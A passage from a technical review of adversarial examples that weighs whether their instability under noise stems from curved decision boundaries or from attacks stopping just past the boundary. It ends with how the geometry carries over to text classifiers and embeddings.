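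The other rows show that total distortion can't explain the differences either. Attacks on FC100-100-10 and C-512 have similar distortions (0.086 and 0.10), yet the adversarial pictures are six times as persistent in FC100-100-10. The boundary may be more curved in C-512, or the attacks on C-512 may have stopped closer to the boundary. Bell and colleagues don't report how far beyond the boundary each adversarial picture lies, which we would need to know to tell which explanation is right.

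They also suggest that networks with more parameters tend to have more curved boundaries, and therefore less persistent adversarial examples. The drop in persistence from single-layer to convolutional networks fits this explanation. Among the convolutional networks, however, adversarial persistence rises with size, from 0.027 with two channels to 0.093 with 512.

### The drop at the boundary

The results so far establish that adversarial examples are unstable in the larger networks. The main evidence that curvature is responsible comes from a different measurement. Bell and colleagues drew a straight path from an image of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labels "indigo bunting", and computed the persistence of images along it. Persistence dropped right around the point where the label changed. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, since persistence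 would otherwise be roughly the same on both sides.

If the boundary is flat, noise pushes the same share of copies across it from a point one unit in front as from a point one unit behind. Persistence would therefore fall as the path approached the boundary and recover at the same rate afterwards. If persistence stays low after the crossing, the boundary probably bends around the region on the far side.

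The plot shows a single path. In an appendix, Bell and colleagues repeat the plot with other values of γ and add one more path, from a goldfinch to "alligator lizard", where the choice of γ mattered more. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of the path covered, not the distance from the boundary. If the path ends soon after crossing the boundary, it ends before persistence can recover, and a flat boundary could produce a similar plot.

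The bisection search also affects the shape of the drop in persistence. Very close to a smooth boundary, weak noise moves about half of an image's copies across it, regardless of which side the image is on or how the boundary bends farther away. Under the strict definition, persistence must therefore shrink to zero on both sides. A search that starts with stronger noise can miss this on the original side if the boundary bends away and most of the strongly disturbed copies keep the original label. A one-sided drop would then be evidence of curvature at the scale of the stronger noise, but it would not be a drop in persistence under the strict definition.

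Bell and colleagues followed this up by measuring the angle at which straight paths cross the boundary. At each crossing, they sampled 5,000 nearby points using noise with σ = 0.000001, then used attacks and bisection to move each point onto the boundary. These points lie almost in a plane, and the direction in which they vary least is perpendicular to it. Paths between two ordinary test images and paths from a test image to an adversarial one both tended to cross the boundary at a slant, but the paths to adversarial images crossed closer to a right angle.

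This is roughly what we would expect without any curvature. The smallest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so a good attack should meet it at nearly a right angle, but there is no reason to expect the same of the line between two ordinary images. The angle shows the boundary's orientation at a point, not its curvature. The cloud of points is also so small that, in a ReLU network, it will usually lie on one of the flat pieces that make up the boundary.

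Bell and colleagues conjecture from the persistence and angle results that adversarial examples lie near regions surrounded by negatively curved structures, whose surfaces make small angles with the lines between ordinary images. They presumably use "negatively curved" as the 2018 paper does, which would mean that the boundary curls around the adversarial example. They also write that sharp drops in persistence correspond with slanted crossings. Their angle measurements fit poorly with this, because they found the drop on a path to an adversarial image, and such paths cross the boundary at less of a slant than paths between ordinary images.

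### Robust models have flatter boundaries

More evidence that curvature matters comes from comparing ordinary models with ones that resist attacks. The usual way to make a model resistant is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) gave already trained networks some adversarial training and found that their boundaries moved away from the images and looked flatter in cross-section. The curvature of the loss also fell sharply.

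They then asked whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. In a theorem, they approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, ν the largest curvature of the loss, and u the direction in which it occurs. The smallest perturbation r then satisfies

(|g|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/|g|²) − 1) ≤ |r| ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

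The two limits coincide when g and u point the same way. If we set |g| and c to 1 in that case, the smallest perturbation has length 1 when the loss is linear, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12. With the gradient and the starting loss fixed, the perturbation needed gets smaller as curvature increases.

The attack succeeds because the boundary is closer. The theorem therefore implies that curvature affects where the boundary lies, but not that an adversarial example is unstable for any reason other than closeness. It also concerns the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the direction of greatest curvature was strongly aligned with the gradient. On a scale where 1 means parallel, the average alignment was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, against about 0.02 for random directions. The gradient points roughly straight at the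 boundary, whereas the boundary bends in directions that run along its surface. Curvature along the gradient mostly means that the loss gets steeper on the way to the boundary, which brings the boundary closer without bending it.

To test whether curvature causes vulnerability, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature, a method called CURE. It computes the loss gradient at an image and again after a short step in roughly the direction of the gradient, then penalises the squared difference. On CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, an ordinary ResNet-18 got every attacked image wrong. Its accuracy rose to 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. For WideResNet, a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. CURE's accuracy hardly changed under longer attacks or an attack that doesn't use gradients,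 so the penalty had not simply hidden the gradients from the attacker.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works because it lowers curvature. Their curvature penalty recovers most of the benefit without using adversarial examples, which is good evidence that smoothing the loss helps. But the penalty acts mainly along the gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary's curvature. They describe the resulting robustness as "on par" with adversarial training in the abstract but "slightly worse" later, and suggest that effects beyond second-order curvature, or poorly chosen settings, may explain the gap.

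Later work often combined limits on curvature with other methods. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) combines adversarial training with low-curvature activation functions, which a network applies to the output of each unit. These functions largely prevented robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new images declines as adversarial training continues. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses limits on the curvature of each layer to calculate an upper limit for the whole network. This upper limit can serve as a training penalty or help to guarantee a distance within which no attack succeeds. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues regard flatness as a general property of robust models, and point out that randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a model's decisions over noisy copies of the input, also reduces curvature.

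Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, objects that most of this work measures the curvature of losses or scores, and instead estimates the curvature of the decision boundary, using only the labels that a model returns. The method starts with a source image and a point on the boundary, and takes a plane that contains both and an estimated direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then searches within the plane for a second boundary point. Many circles of different radii pass through both boundary points, and each circle has its own nearest point to the source image. The method searches along these nearest points until the label changes, and the circle where this happens gives the estimated curvature.

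Sun scales each slice so that the distance from the source image to the first boundary point is 1. A curvature of 1 therefore means that the boundary's radius of curvature equals that distance, and a curvature of 25 means that the radius is one twenty-fifth of it. The results are averages of logarithms. These must be natural logarithms, because Sun discards estimates above 1,000, so base-10 averages could not exceed 3, and some of the reported averages do.

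For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average log curvature was between 3.24 and 3.44 at distances of 30 to 80 from the source image. For three adversarially trained versions, it was between 0.17 and 2.36. The standard model's boundary was therefore 11 to 22 times as curved as the robust models' boundaries at the shortest distances, and about three to four times as curved at the longest. Robust models also had flatter boundaries on CIFAR-10, but curvature is less closely related to the degree of robustness than Sun suggests. One CIFAR-10 network that classified 78.8% of attacked images correctly had a flatter boundary at every distance than another that classified 83.7% correctly.

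These estimates are somewhat uncertain because each describes a single slice. A slice that isn't perpendicular to a surface can exaggerate its curvature, just as cutting an orange near the top gives a smaller circle than cutting it through the middle. Sun found that the estimated perpendicular direction was off by 38 to 48 degrees within the slice, depending on the number of queries, and that the estimated curvature fell somewhat as the direction improved. The estimates also have no sign, so they don't show which way the boundary bends. Still, the gap between standard and robust models is large, and it appears in two datasets and several kinds of robust training.

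### Curved places within one model

The claim in the detection literature is that adversarial examples lie where a model's boundary is more curved than elsewhere. This doesn't follow from the claim that robust models have flatter boundaries, which compares different models rather than places within one model. Suppose one model's boundary is a circle of radius 1 and another's is a circle of radius 10. The second boundary is flatter, but each circle is equally curved everywhere, so adversarial examples in either model are not near a more curved part of the boundary than other points are.

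The persistence measurements compare inputs within one model, but ordinary and adversarial images usually differ in their distance to the boundary as well as in the boundary's shape. Sun's measurements handle this better because they measure the boundary's curvature in the standard ImageNet model at several distances from the source image. They also distinguish between targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, and untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. The table converts Sun's average logarithms back into curvatures.

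| Distance from the source image | Scaled curvature, targeted | Scaled curvature, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| 10–20 | 11.4 | 1.13 |
| 20–30 | 18.7 | 0.69 |
| 30–40 | 25.5 | 0.41 |

Untargeted attacks meet a far flatter boundary than targeted attacks do, yet most attacks make faster progress against it. Sun concludes that curvature can't simply be read as a measure of how fast an attack converges or how often it succeeds. A likely reason for the difference is that a target class is one small region among a thousand, with neighbours on many sides, while an untargeted attack only has to leave its starting class.

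The table also doesn't support a general rule that the boundary is most curved close to an image, where successful adversarial examples lie. For targeted attacks, the scaled curvature falls as the attack gets closer to the image, but the scaling multiplies curvature by distance, so some of that fall is automatic. Dividing by the middle of each distance range gives a rough unscaled curvature of 1.9 at distances of 0 to 10 and 0.7 at 30 to 40, so the boundary is more curved closer to the image. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 0.4 at distances below 1 and 0.9 between 3 and 4, so the boundary is less curved closer to the image.

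Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain how a model could be vulnerable almost everywhere without sharp bends. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. They argue that early in training the decision boundary moves until it lies almost along this surface, and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. In support, they report that the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 fell quickly in the first rounds of training and then stopped falling.

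Bell and colleagues compare their conjecture with this model and treat high curvature or sharp corners as essential to Shamir's theory. But Shamir and colleagues describe the dimples as shallow and the bending as gentle. They attribute the tiny size of attacks to how steeply the classifier's confidence changes in directions off the surface that holds the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a simplified case in which this surface is completely flat and the perturbations are at right angles to it.

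The dimpled manifold model fits poorly with the evidence from robust models. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples and so bend the boundary more sharply, but the measurements show flatter boundaries. Both may be true at different scales. Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating up decision boundaries*, started random walks at ordinary images and estimated how likely the walks were to hit a wrongly labelled region. They compared this probability with the region's volume, since a thin spike is easier to hit than a compact region of the same volume.

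Adversarial training and training with noise both made the boundaries flatter by an older measure based on distance. The boundaries did not settle at the value for a flat surface by the random-walk measure, although the remaining bend for CIFAR-10 was gentle, with a radius about twelve times that of the neighbourhood Georgiev and colleagues examined. The share of images with very spiky surroundings rose from up to 1.3% with ordinary training to 2.1% with adversarial training and 2.6% with noise. A model's boundary can therefore be flatter overall but have more sharp features in a few places. Georgiev and colleagues measured the surroundings of ordinary images only, so their results don't show whether adversarial examples are more likely to end up near those features.

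## The case that closeness to the boundary explains the instability

Much of the evidence that curvature causes the instability can be explained more simply by the attacks stopping just across the decision boundary. Adversarial images that close to the boundary would be unstable even if it were perfectly flat.

### Noise at a flat boundary

Suppose an adversarial image lies a distance D beyond a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Movement along the boundary doesn't affect the label. Movement straight towards or away from the boundary also has standard deviation s, whatever the number of dimensions, so the image keeps its label with probability

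P = Φ(D/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is 0.5 for z = 0, 0.84 for z = 1 and 0.98 for z = 2.

If an attack moves an image by 1 unit and stops 0.01 units beyond a flat boundary, noise with s = 0.1 changes the label of 46% of the adversarial image's noisy copies. The same noise practically never changes the label of the original image, which is 0.99 units from the boundary. Because the boundary is flat, the difference in stability comes entirely from distance.

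At a flat boundary, the formula gives a P of 0.7 when s is 1.9 times D, so persistence is 1.9 times the distance to the boundary. For the largest convolutional network that Bell and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, adversarial pictures had an average persistence of 0.093, which a flat boundary would produce if the attack stopped about 0.05 units past it. The attack was about 2.8 units long (a distortion of 0.10 times √784), so an overshoot of less than 2% is enough to explain the result. In the smaller network FC100-100-10, where adversarial pictures were six times as persistent, the overshoot would have to be about 12%. Both figures are plausible for an attack that searches for a small perturbation, but nobody can check them without the distances to the boundary.

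However, a single flat boundary can't explain all of the results. Noise would push at most half of the copies across such a boundary, yet some adversarial labels in the same experiments disappeared almost completely as the noise grew. Either the boundary curves around those images, or the images lie close to the boundaries of several classes. The noisy copies often fell into a third class, which fits the second possibility.

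### Vulnerability in linear models

Adversarial examples also exist in linear models, whose decision boundaries are flat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, matching the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by about 1.5. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.03.

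Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into the fast gradient sign method, which changes each input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This model's decision boundary is exactly flat, so adversarial examples don't require curvature.

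Curvature may not be harmful in itself. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall with distance from a central point and whose boundaries are therefore curved. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. A maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the RBF network was also much less accurate on ordinary variations of its inputs.

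The linear account explains why adversarial examples exist, but it does not by itself explain why they are unstable. A fast gradient sign attack takes a step of fixed size and may end up well beyond the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the attack direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, so these adversarial examples occupied broad regions instead of fine pockets. In a linear model, an adversarial example that is misclassified with high confidence lies far from the boundary and is stable under noise. Like the closeness explanation, the linear account therefore predicts instability only for attacks that stop soon after crossing the boundary.

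*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption that a network is linear around each input. It found that ordinary images and their fast gradient sign versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This is a good objection to the literal version of the linear account, but a weaker one to the closeness explanation, which only needs the boundary to be roughly flat over the distance the noise covers. A path can cross many linear pieces whose slopes hardly differ, and non-linearity on the way to the boundary doesn't necessarily bend the boundary.

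Universal perturbations don't strictly need curvature either. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that a small universal perturbation exists if the boundary is locally flat and the directions perpendicular to it near different images lie approximately in a shared subspace of few dimensions.

### Random noise and the smallest perturbation

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much a boundary can curve before it stops behaving like a flat one. They built on a framework from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) for comparing adversarial and random noise. They restrict the attacker to perturbations from a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, which allows any perturbation when m equals the input dimension d and only a single random direction when m is 1.

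If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation within the subspace that crosses it is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. For a single random direction, the factor is √d, or about 400 for ImageNet. But for a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, so the perturbation may still be too small to notice.

For curved boundaries, they proved that the same rule holds to within a modest factor if

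κ|r| ≤ 0.2m/(ζd)

where |r| is the distance to the boundary and ζ is a constant that is at least 1 and close to 1 when m is large. They define κ in an unusual way. At each boundary point, they fit the largest possible ball into the region on either side, and κ is one divided by the smallest radius they find anywhere. A single sharp bend can therefore determine κ, whereas the mean curvature might hardly register it.

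For m = d/100, the condition requires the radius of curvature to be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in ImageNet, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary that fails it may still behave as though it were flat.

The rule worked well in practice. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, with subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. On average, the measured perturbations were between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as the rule predicts. A boundary that bulges a little towards ordinary images would produce this slight excess, but so would an attack that misses the shortest route within the subspace. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where those of different classes met. These measurements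 didn't include a single random direction, the case closest to adding noise.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √d rule to Gaussian noise. They also replaced the limit on curvature with a looser flatness condition, which requires the nearby boundary to fit between two parallel planes. A ReLU network can satisfy this condition even though its boundary has creases.

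Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-boundary formula to predict the distance to the boundary from the effect of noise. If a share μ of the noisy copies get a wrong label, then

D = −sΦ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% at s = 0.1 implies that the boundary is 0.23 units away. For a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noise vector at that level is 5.5 units long, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary.

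Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which networks misclassified each test image 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps within a size limit. They tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy or adversarial images. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to what a linear model predicts from the noise level. They conclude that an oddly shaped boundary isn't needed to explain adversarial examples.

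Individual images fitted the formula less closely. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the class "miniature poodle", and the attack found it at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri" at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies in that test should have received that label, but Ford and colleagues report the share only for the poodle. For a CIFAR-10 image, the error rate they report implies a predicted distance of 0.115, but they print 0.081, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

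They also point out that, among all error sets containing a given share of noisy images, one with a flat boundary leaves the typical noisy image furthest from an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small test error means the average point is near a mistake, whatever the model. Flattening a boundary therefore can't remove nearby errors unless the error rate also falls.

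### Adding curvature to the formula

The formula for a flat boundary is easy to extend to a curved one. The extension is our own calculation, not a published result. Let t be the distance that noise moves an image towards the nearest boundary point, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be its movements along the d − 1 principal directions. Near that point, the boundary lies approximately at

t = D − ½(κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + …)

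where a curvature κ is positive if the boundary curves around the image. Each u² averages s², so sideways movement brings the boundary closer by s²(d − 1)κ̄/2 on average, where κ̄ is the mean curvature. If we replace the sum by its average and write k for the size of the mean curvature, the image keeps its label with probability

P ≈ Φ(D/s ± s(d − 1)k/2)

The sign is minus on the enclosed side, where the boundary curves around the image, and plus on the open side, where it bulges towards the image.

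If D = s = 1, d − 1 = 10,000 and k = 0.0002, the curvature term is 1 × 10,000 × 0.0002/2 = 1. The image keeps its label in 84% of noisy copies if the boundary is flat, 50% if the image is on the enclosed side, and 98% if it is on the open side. If the curvature is the same in every direction, this boundary is part of a sphere with a radius of 5,000, which is 5,000 times the image's distance from the boundary, so it would look flat in any picture. The curvature still has a large effect because the noise moves the image about 100 units sideways, and the boundary bends by one unit over that distance.

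The calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that only one boundary matters. It also assumes that the curvature stays about the same across the area the noise reaches. The noise here reaches a hundred times as far as the boundary, so this is a strong assumption for a neural network. Finally, many directions must share the curvature, so that the sum stays close to its average. If all the curvature were in a single direction, the share on the enclosed side would be 57% instead of 50%.

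A few curved directions can still matter if the noise is strong enough, so whether such a boundary counts as nearly flat depends on the noise. The boundary in the earlier example had 50 curved directions, 3,021 flat ones and a mean curvature of only −0.0005. Its curvature term is a barely noticeable 0.075 for noise with s = 0.1, but 0.75 for s = 1.

Distance and curvature can also produce identical results. In the example, an image on the enclosed side at a distance of 1 keeps its label as often as an image exactly on a flat boundary. An image on the open side at a distance of 1 keeps its label as often as one at a distance of 2 from a flat boundary. So if adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones, we can't tell which explanation is right unless the two groups are equally far from the boundary.

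Some summaries of the 2018 work don't distinguish random noise from perturbations whose direction an attacker chooses. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, write that a network is "most vulnerable where its decision boundary is positively curved". The formula predicts this for random noise when the distance to the boundary is fixed. But an attacker who can choose the direction needs a perturbation only as long as the distance to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

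### Which image experiments control for distance

Most of the experiments behind the curvature explanation don't compare images at equal distances from the boundary. The ones that do account for distance used ordinary images.

| Evidence | Is distance controlled? |
|---|---|
| Sign of the mean curvature, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) | No. Perturbed images are just across the boundary, and originals are further away |
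| Persistence of ordinary and adversarial images, Bell and colleagues | No. The distances are unknown |
| Drop in persistence along a path, Bell and colleagues | Partly. The path can pass through equal distances on both sides, but the plot doesn't show them |
| Adversarial training and the curvature penalty, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | No. Robust networks also have more distant boundaries |
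| Boundary curvature in standard and robust networks, Sun | Partly. The distances from the source image are known, but Sun didn't measure stability under noise |
| Perturbations in random subspaces, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) | Yes, for ordinary images |
| Noise and the nearest error, Ford and colleagues | Yes, for ordinary images |

The results for ordinary images also apply to adversarial ones. If an attack takes the shortest route across the boundary, noise added to the original image reaches almost the same stretch of boundary as noise added to the adversarial image, only from the opposite side. If that stretch is nearly flat around the original, it must also be nearly flat around the adversarial image.

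Suppose an ordinary image keeps its label in 99% of noisy copies, but its distance to the boundary is 10% less than the flat formula predicts. In the formula for a curved boundary, a curvature term of 0.23 accounts for the difference. An adversarial image at the same boundary would then keep its label in 41% of copies, compared with 50% if the boundary were flat. Closeness would account for the fall from 99% to 50%, and curvature for the remaining nine points. For images that fit the line this well, closeness is by far the more important cause of the instability.

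The flat formula does much worse on the handwritten digits. It predicts that noise must be about 53 times as long as the distance to the boundary to change the label of 30% of an ordinary picture's noisy copies. In the largest convolutional network that Bell and colleagues tested, noise eight times as long as the attack was enough. The attack may have been much longer than the true distance, and such strong noise can reach the boundaries of many classes, but curvature around the ordinary pictures could also contribute. Agreement with the formula at a 1% error rate doesn't guarantee agreement under much stronger noise.

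Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention a further sign that the boundary is fairly flat near ordinary images. Several efficient attacks, like DeepFool, repeatedly treat the boundary near an image as flat. They converge well, which would be surprising if the boundary were strongly curved on that scale.

### Non-robust features and "adversarial bugs"

A single explanation may not cover all adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, divide them into two kinds and find signs of sharp curvature around only one.

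The first kind uses non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. A network that relies on this texture will classify a dog as a cat if an attacker adds it to the dog's picture. Earlier researchers showed that such features exist by training networks on adversarial images with the attackers' wrong labels. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly. Since the training labels looked wrong to a person, the network must have learned from the perturbations.

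Crawford and colleagues call the second kind adversarial bugs. These exploit a flaw in one trained network and have little to do with patterns in the data. To tell the two kinds apart, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They average the copies' output probabilities for the original image and for the adversarial one, then measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. They divide this by the typical distance for two ordinary images with the same pair of labels. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs change about as much as they would for a real change of class. A score near 0 means the outputs barely change, so the adversarial image is probably a bug.

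The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial images that scored below 0.10 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack was 100-step PGD, and the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method for finding weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Attack limit | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
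|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, bugs were common under weak attacks and almost vanished at 8/255. The pattern was similar for a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. There, the percentage fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. With SAM, the percentage on SVHN never rose above 0.2%.

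Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around example images in two random directions to examine its sharpness. The loss around a bug had a sharp minimum, while the loss around an image that used non-robust features looked about as smooth as around an ordinary image. (One sentence in the paper places bugs in areas of *low* curvature, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts the rest of the text.) They also calculated the smallest perturbation that changes the features the networks rely on. Its average length on CIFAR-10 was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust.

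If this is right, only some adversarial examples lie in sharply curved regions. At 8/255, a common limit in research on CIFAR-10, nearly all those made against a network with standard training would lie elsewhere. A further test supports this. At 16/255, ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. Images that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to fool the other copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. However, these changes differ from small random noise. A flip moves the perturbation along with the picture, so the test partly measures whether the perturbation still works in a new position.

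The link between bugs and curvature is weaker than the link between bugs and instability. The plots show the loss, not the decision boundary, and they cover only a few examples. SAM flattens the loss with respect to the network's weights, which doesn't necessarily flatten it with respect to the input. Most importantly, Crawford and colleagues didn't match the images by distance from the boundary, which may affect their score. Copies of a network have slightly different boundaries, so an image that has only just crossed one copy's boundary may still be on the original side of the others. It would score as a bug only because it hadn't gone far enough. Weak attacks produce many such images and strong ones produce few, which matches the pattern in the table. The images designed at 16/255 are harder to explain this way, since the attack had room to go much further, but their distances from the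 boundary are also unknown.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To settle the question for images, researchers could push each adversarial image further into the wrong class until it is as far from the nearest boundary as the original image. They would then add several levels of noise to both and count how many noisy copies keep their label. Any remaining gap in stability would point to curvature. It would also point to curvature if some adversarial images can't be pushed that far because the region around them is too small.

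Using several noise levels would also provide an estimate of the curvature. Rearranging the formula for a curved boundary gives

sΦ⁻¹(P) = D − s²(d − 1)κ̄/2

A plot of the left-hand side against s² should be a straight line that starts at the distance D. The line is level if the boundary is flat and slopes downwards if the boundary curves around the image. A bend in the line would suggest that the curvature changes with scale or that other boundaries are involved. With 1,000 noisy copies at each noise level, the sampling error for a share of 84% is about one percentage point, so an effect like the one in the example would be easy to see.

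The experiment needs a third group of images, because the first two are on different sides of the boundary, and that alone could explain even a clear difference between them. Researchers could take points on the lines between ordinary images of different classes, at the same distance from the boundary as the other groups. If these were as unstable as the adversarial images, the curvature would be a general property of the boundary rather than specific to the places where attacks end. Recording the new label of each noisy copy would help distinguish a curved boundary between two classes from a corner where several classes meet.

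Measuring the distance to the boundary is the hardest part. An attack gives only an upper bound on that distance. If it misses a nearer boundary more often for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, the adversarial images will seem unusually unstable for their measured distance, and the result will look like curvature. Researchers could reduce this risk by running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation. For small networks, they could avoid it by calculating the minimum distance exactly with mixed-integer programming.

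## What a decision boundary means when the input is text

The experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations for images requires pushing an input slightly further into the wrong class and adding noise of a chosen strength. Neither works on a sentence, because there is no text one per cent of the way from "the acting is superb" to "the acting is splendid", and adding a little noise to "superb" doesn't produce a word.

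### Texts as isolated points

Texts are isolated points, and usually none of them lies exactly on the decision boundary, because that would require two scores to tie by coincidence. The smallest perturbation of a text is a minimum number of edits, which has a size but no direction, so it can't be perpendicular to a surface. Tangent planes and curvature are defined using smaller and smaller steps, so they don't exist when the smallest possible step is one token. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attributes the difficulty of transferring the framework developed for images to language models to two causes. Text is discrete, and these models produce their output one token at a time.

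The geometry applies again inside the model, once the text has been converted to numbers. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi, Frossard and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier as two functions. The first, E, replaces each of a text's p tokens with its embedding of d numbers, producing a table X of d × p numbers. The second, f, computes the class scores from X. Since f accepts any table of that size, it has a decision boundary in a space of d × p dimensions, and the formulas for r(x) and curvature apply there unchanged.

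But texts and tables do not correspond one to one. Two texts can share a table, for instance if they differ only in a word that the vocabulary lacks. Almost every table also belongs to no text, because the embeddings of a finite vocabulary are isolated points. The boundary could therefore bend sharply in places that correspond to no text.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. One of their aims was to guarantee that a classifier recognises the many ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. A common approach is to draw a small region around the embedding of each known question and verify that the label is the same throughout. Usually, only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region correspond to valid sentences. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer rewordings of the question, and in the extreme case, every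 region could pass without containing any new sentences. A verified region could also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, such as a language model's rewording of one question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. Regions built around the embeddings of actual rewordings were easier to verify and more likely to contain new rewordings.

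Researchers accept the gap because searching through real texts is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) perturbs token embeddings within a small ball during training, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length.

Word substitutions also reach few of the directions in which a boundary could bend. Suppose a review has 20 tokens, each with ten acceptable synonyms, and each embedding has 128 numbers. The space of tables then has 2,560 dimensions. Each swap moves X by a fixed vector, and the vectors add, so all 11²⁰ versions of the review lie in a subspace of at most 200 dimensions. The boundary's curvature along the other 2,360 dimensions doesn't affect their labels. In the 2018 measurements on images, the boundary was clearly curved along only a few of the 3,071 directions. If the same is true for text, curvature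 matters only to the extent that synonym swaps move X along the curved directions.

"Embedding space" is ambiguous too, because each layer of a model has its own. A classifier's last step is typically linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the last layer's space, but it needn't be flat in the first layer's. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) traced a flat boundary at the last layer back to the input in networks with random weights, and found that some of the boundary's principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers. A claim that an adversarial text lies near a curved boundary is therefore incomplete unless the layer is specified.

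### The distance between two words

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each token's embedding to the nearest other one in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. Their analysis covers continuous changes of 0.001 to 0.002 in every coordinate of every token's embedding.

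| Distance to the nearest other token | Size | Multiple of a 0.002 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the vocabulary | 0.030 | 15 |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 36 |
| Median | 0.106 | 53 |
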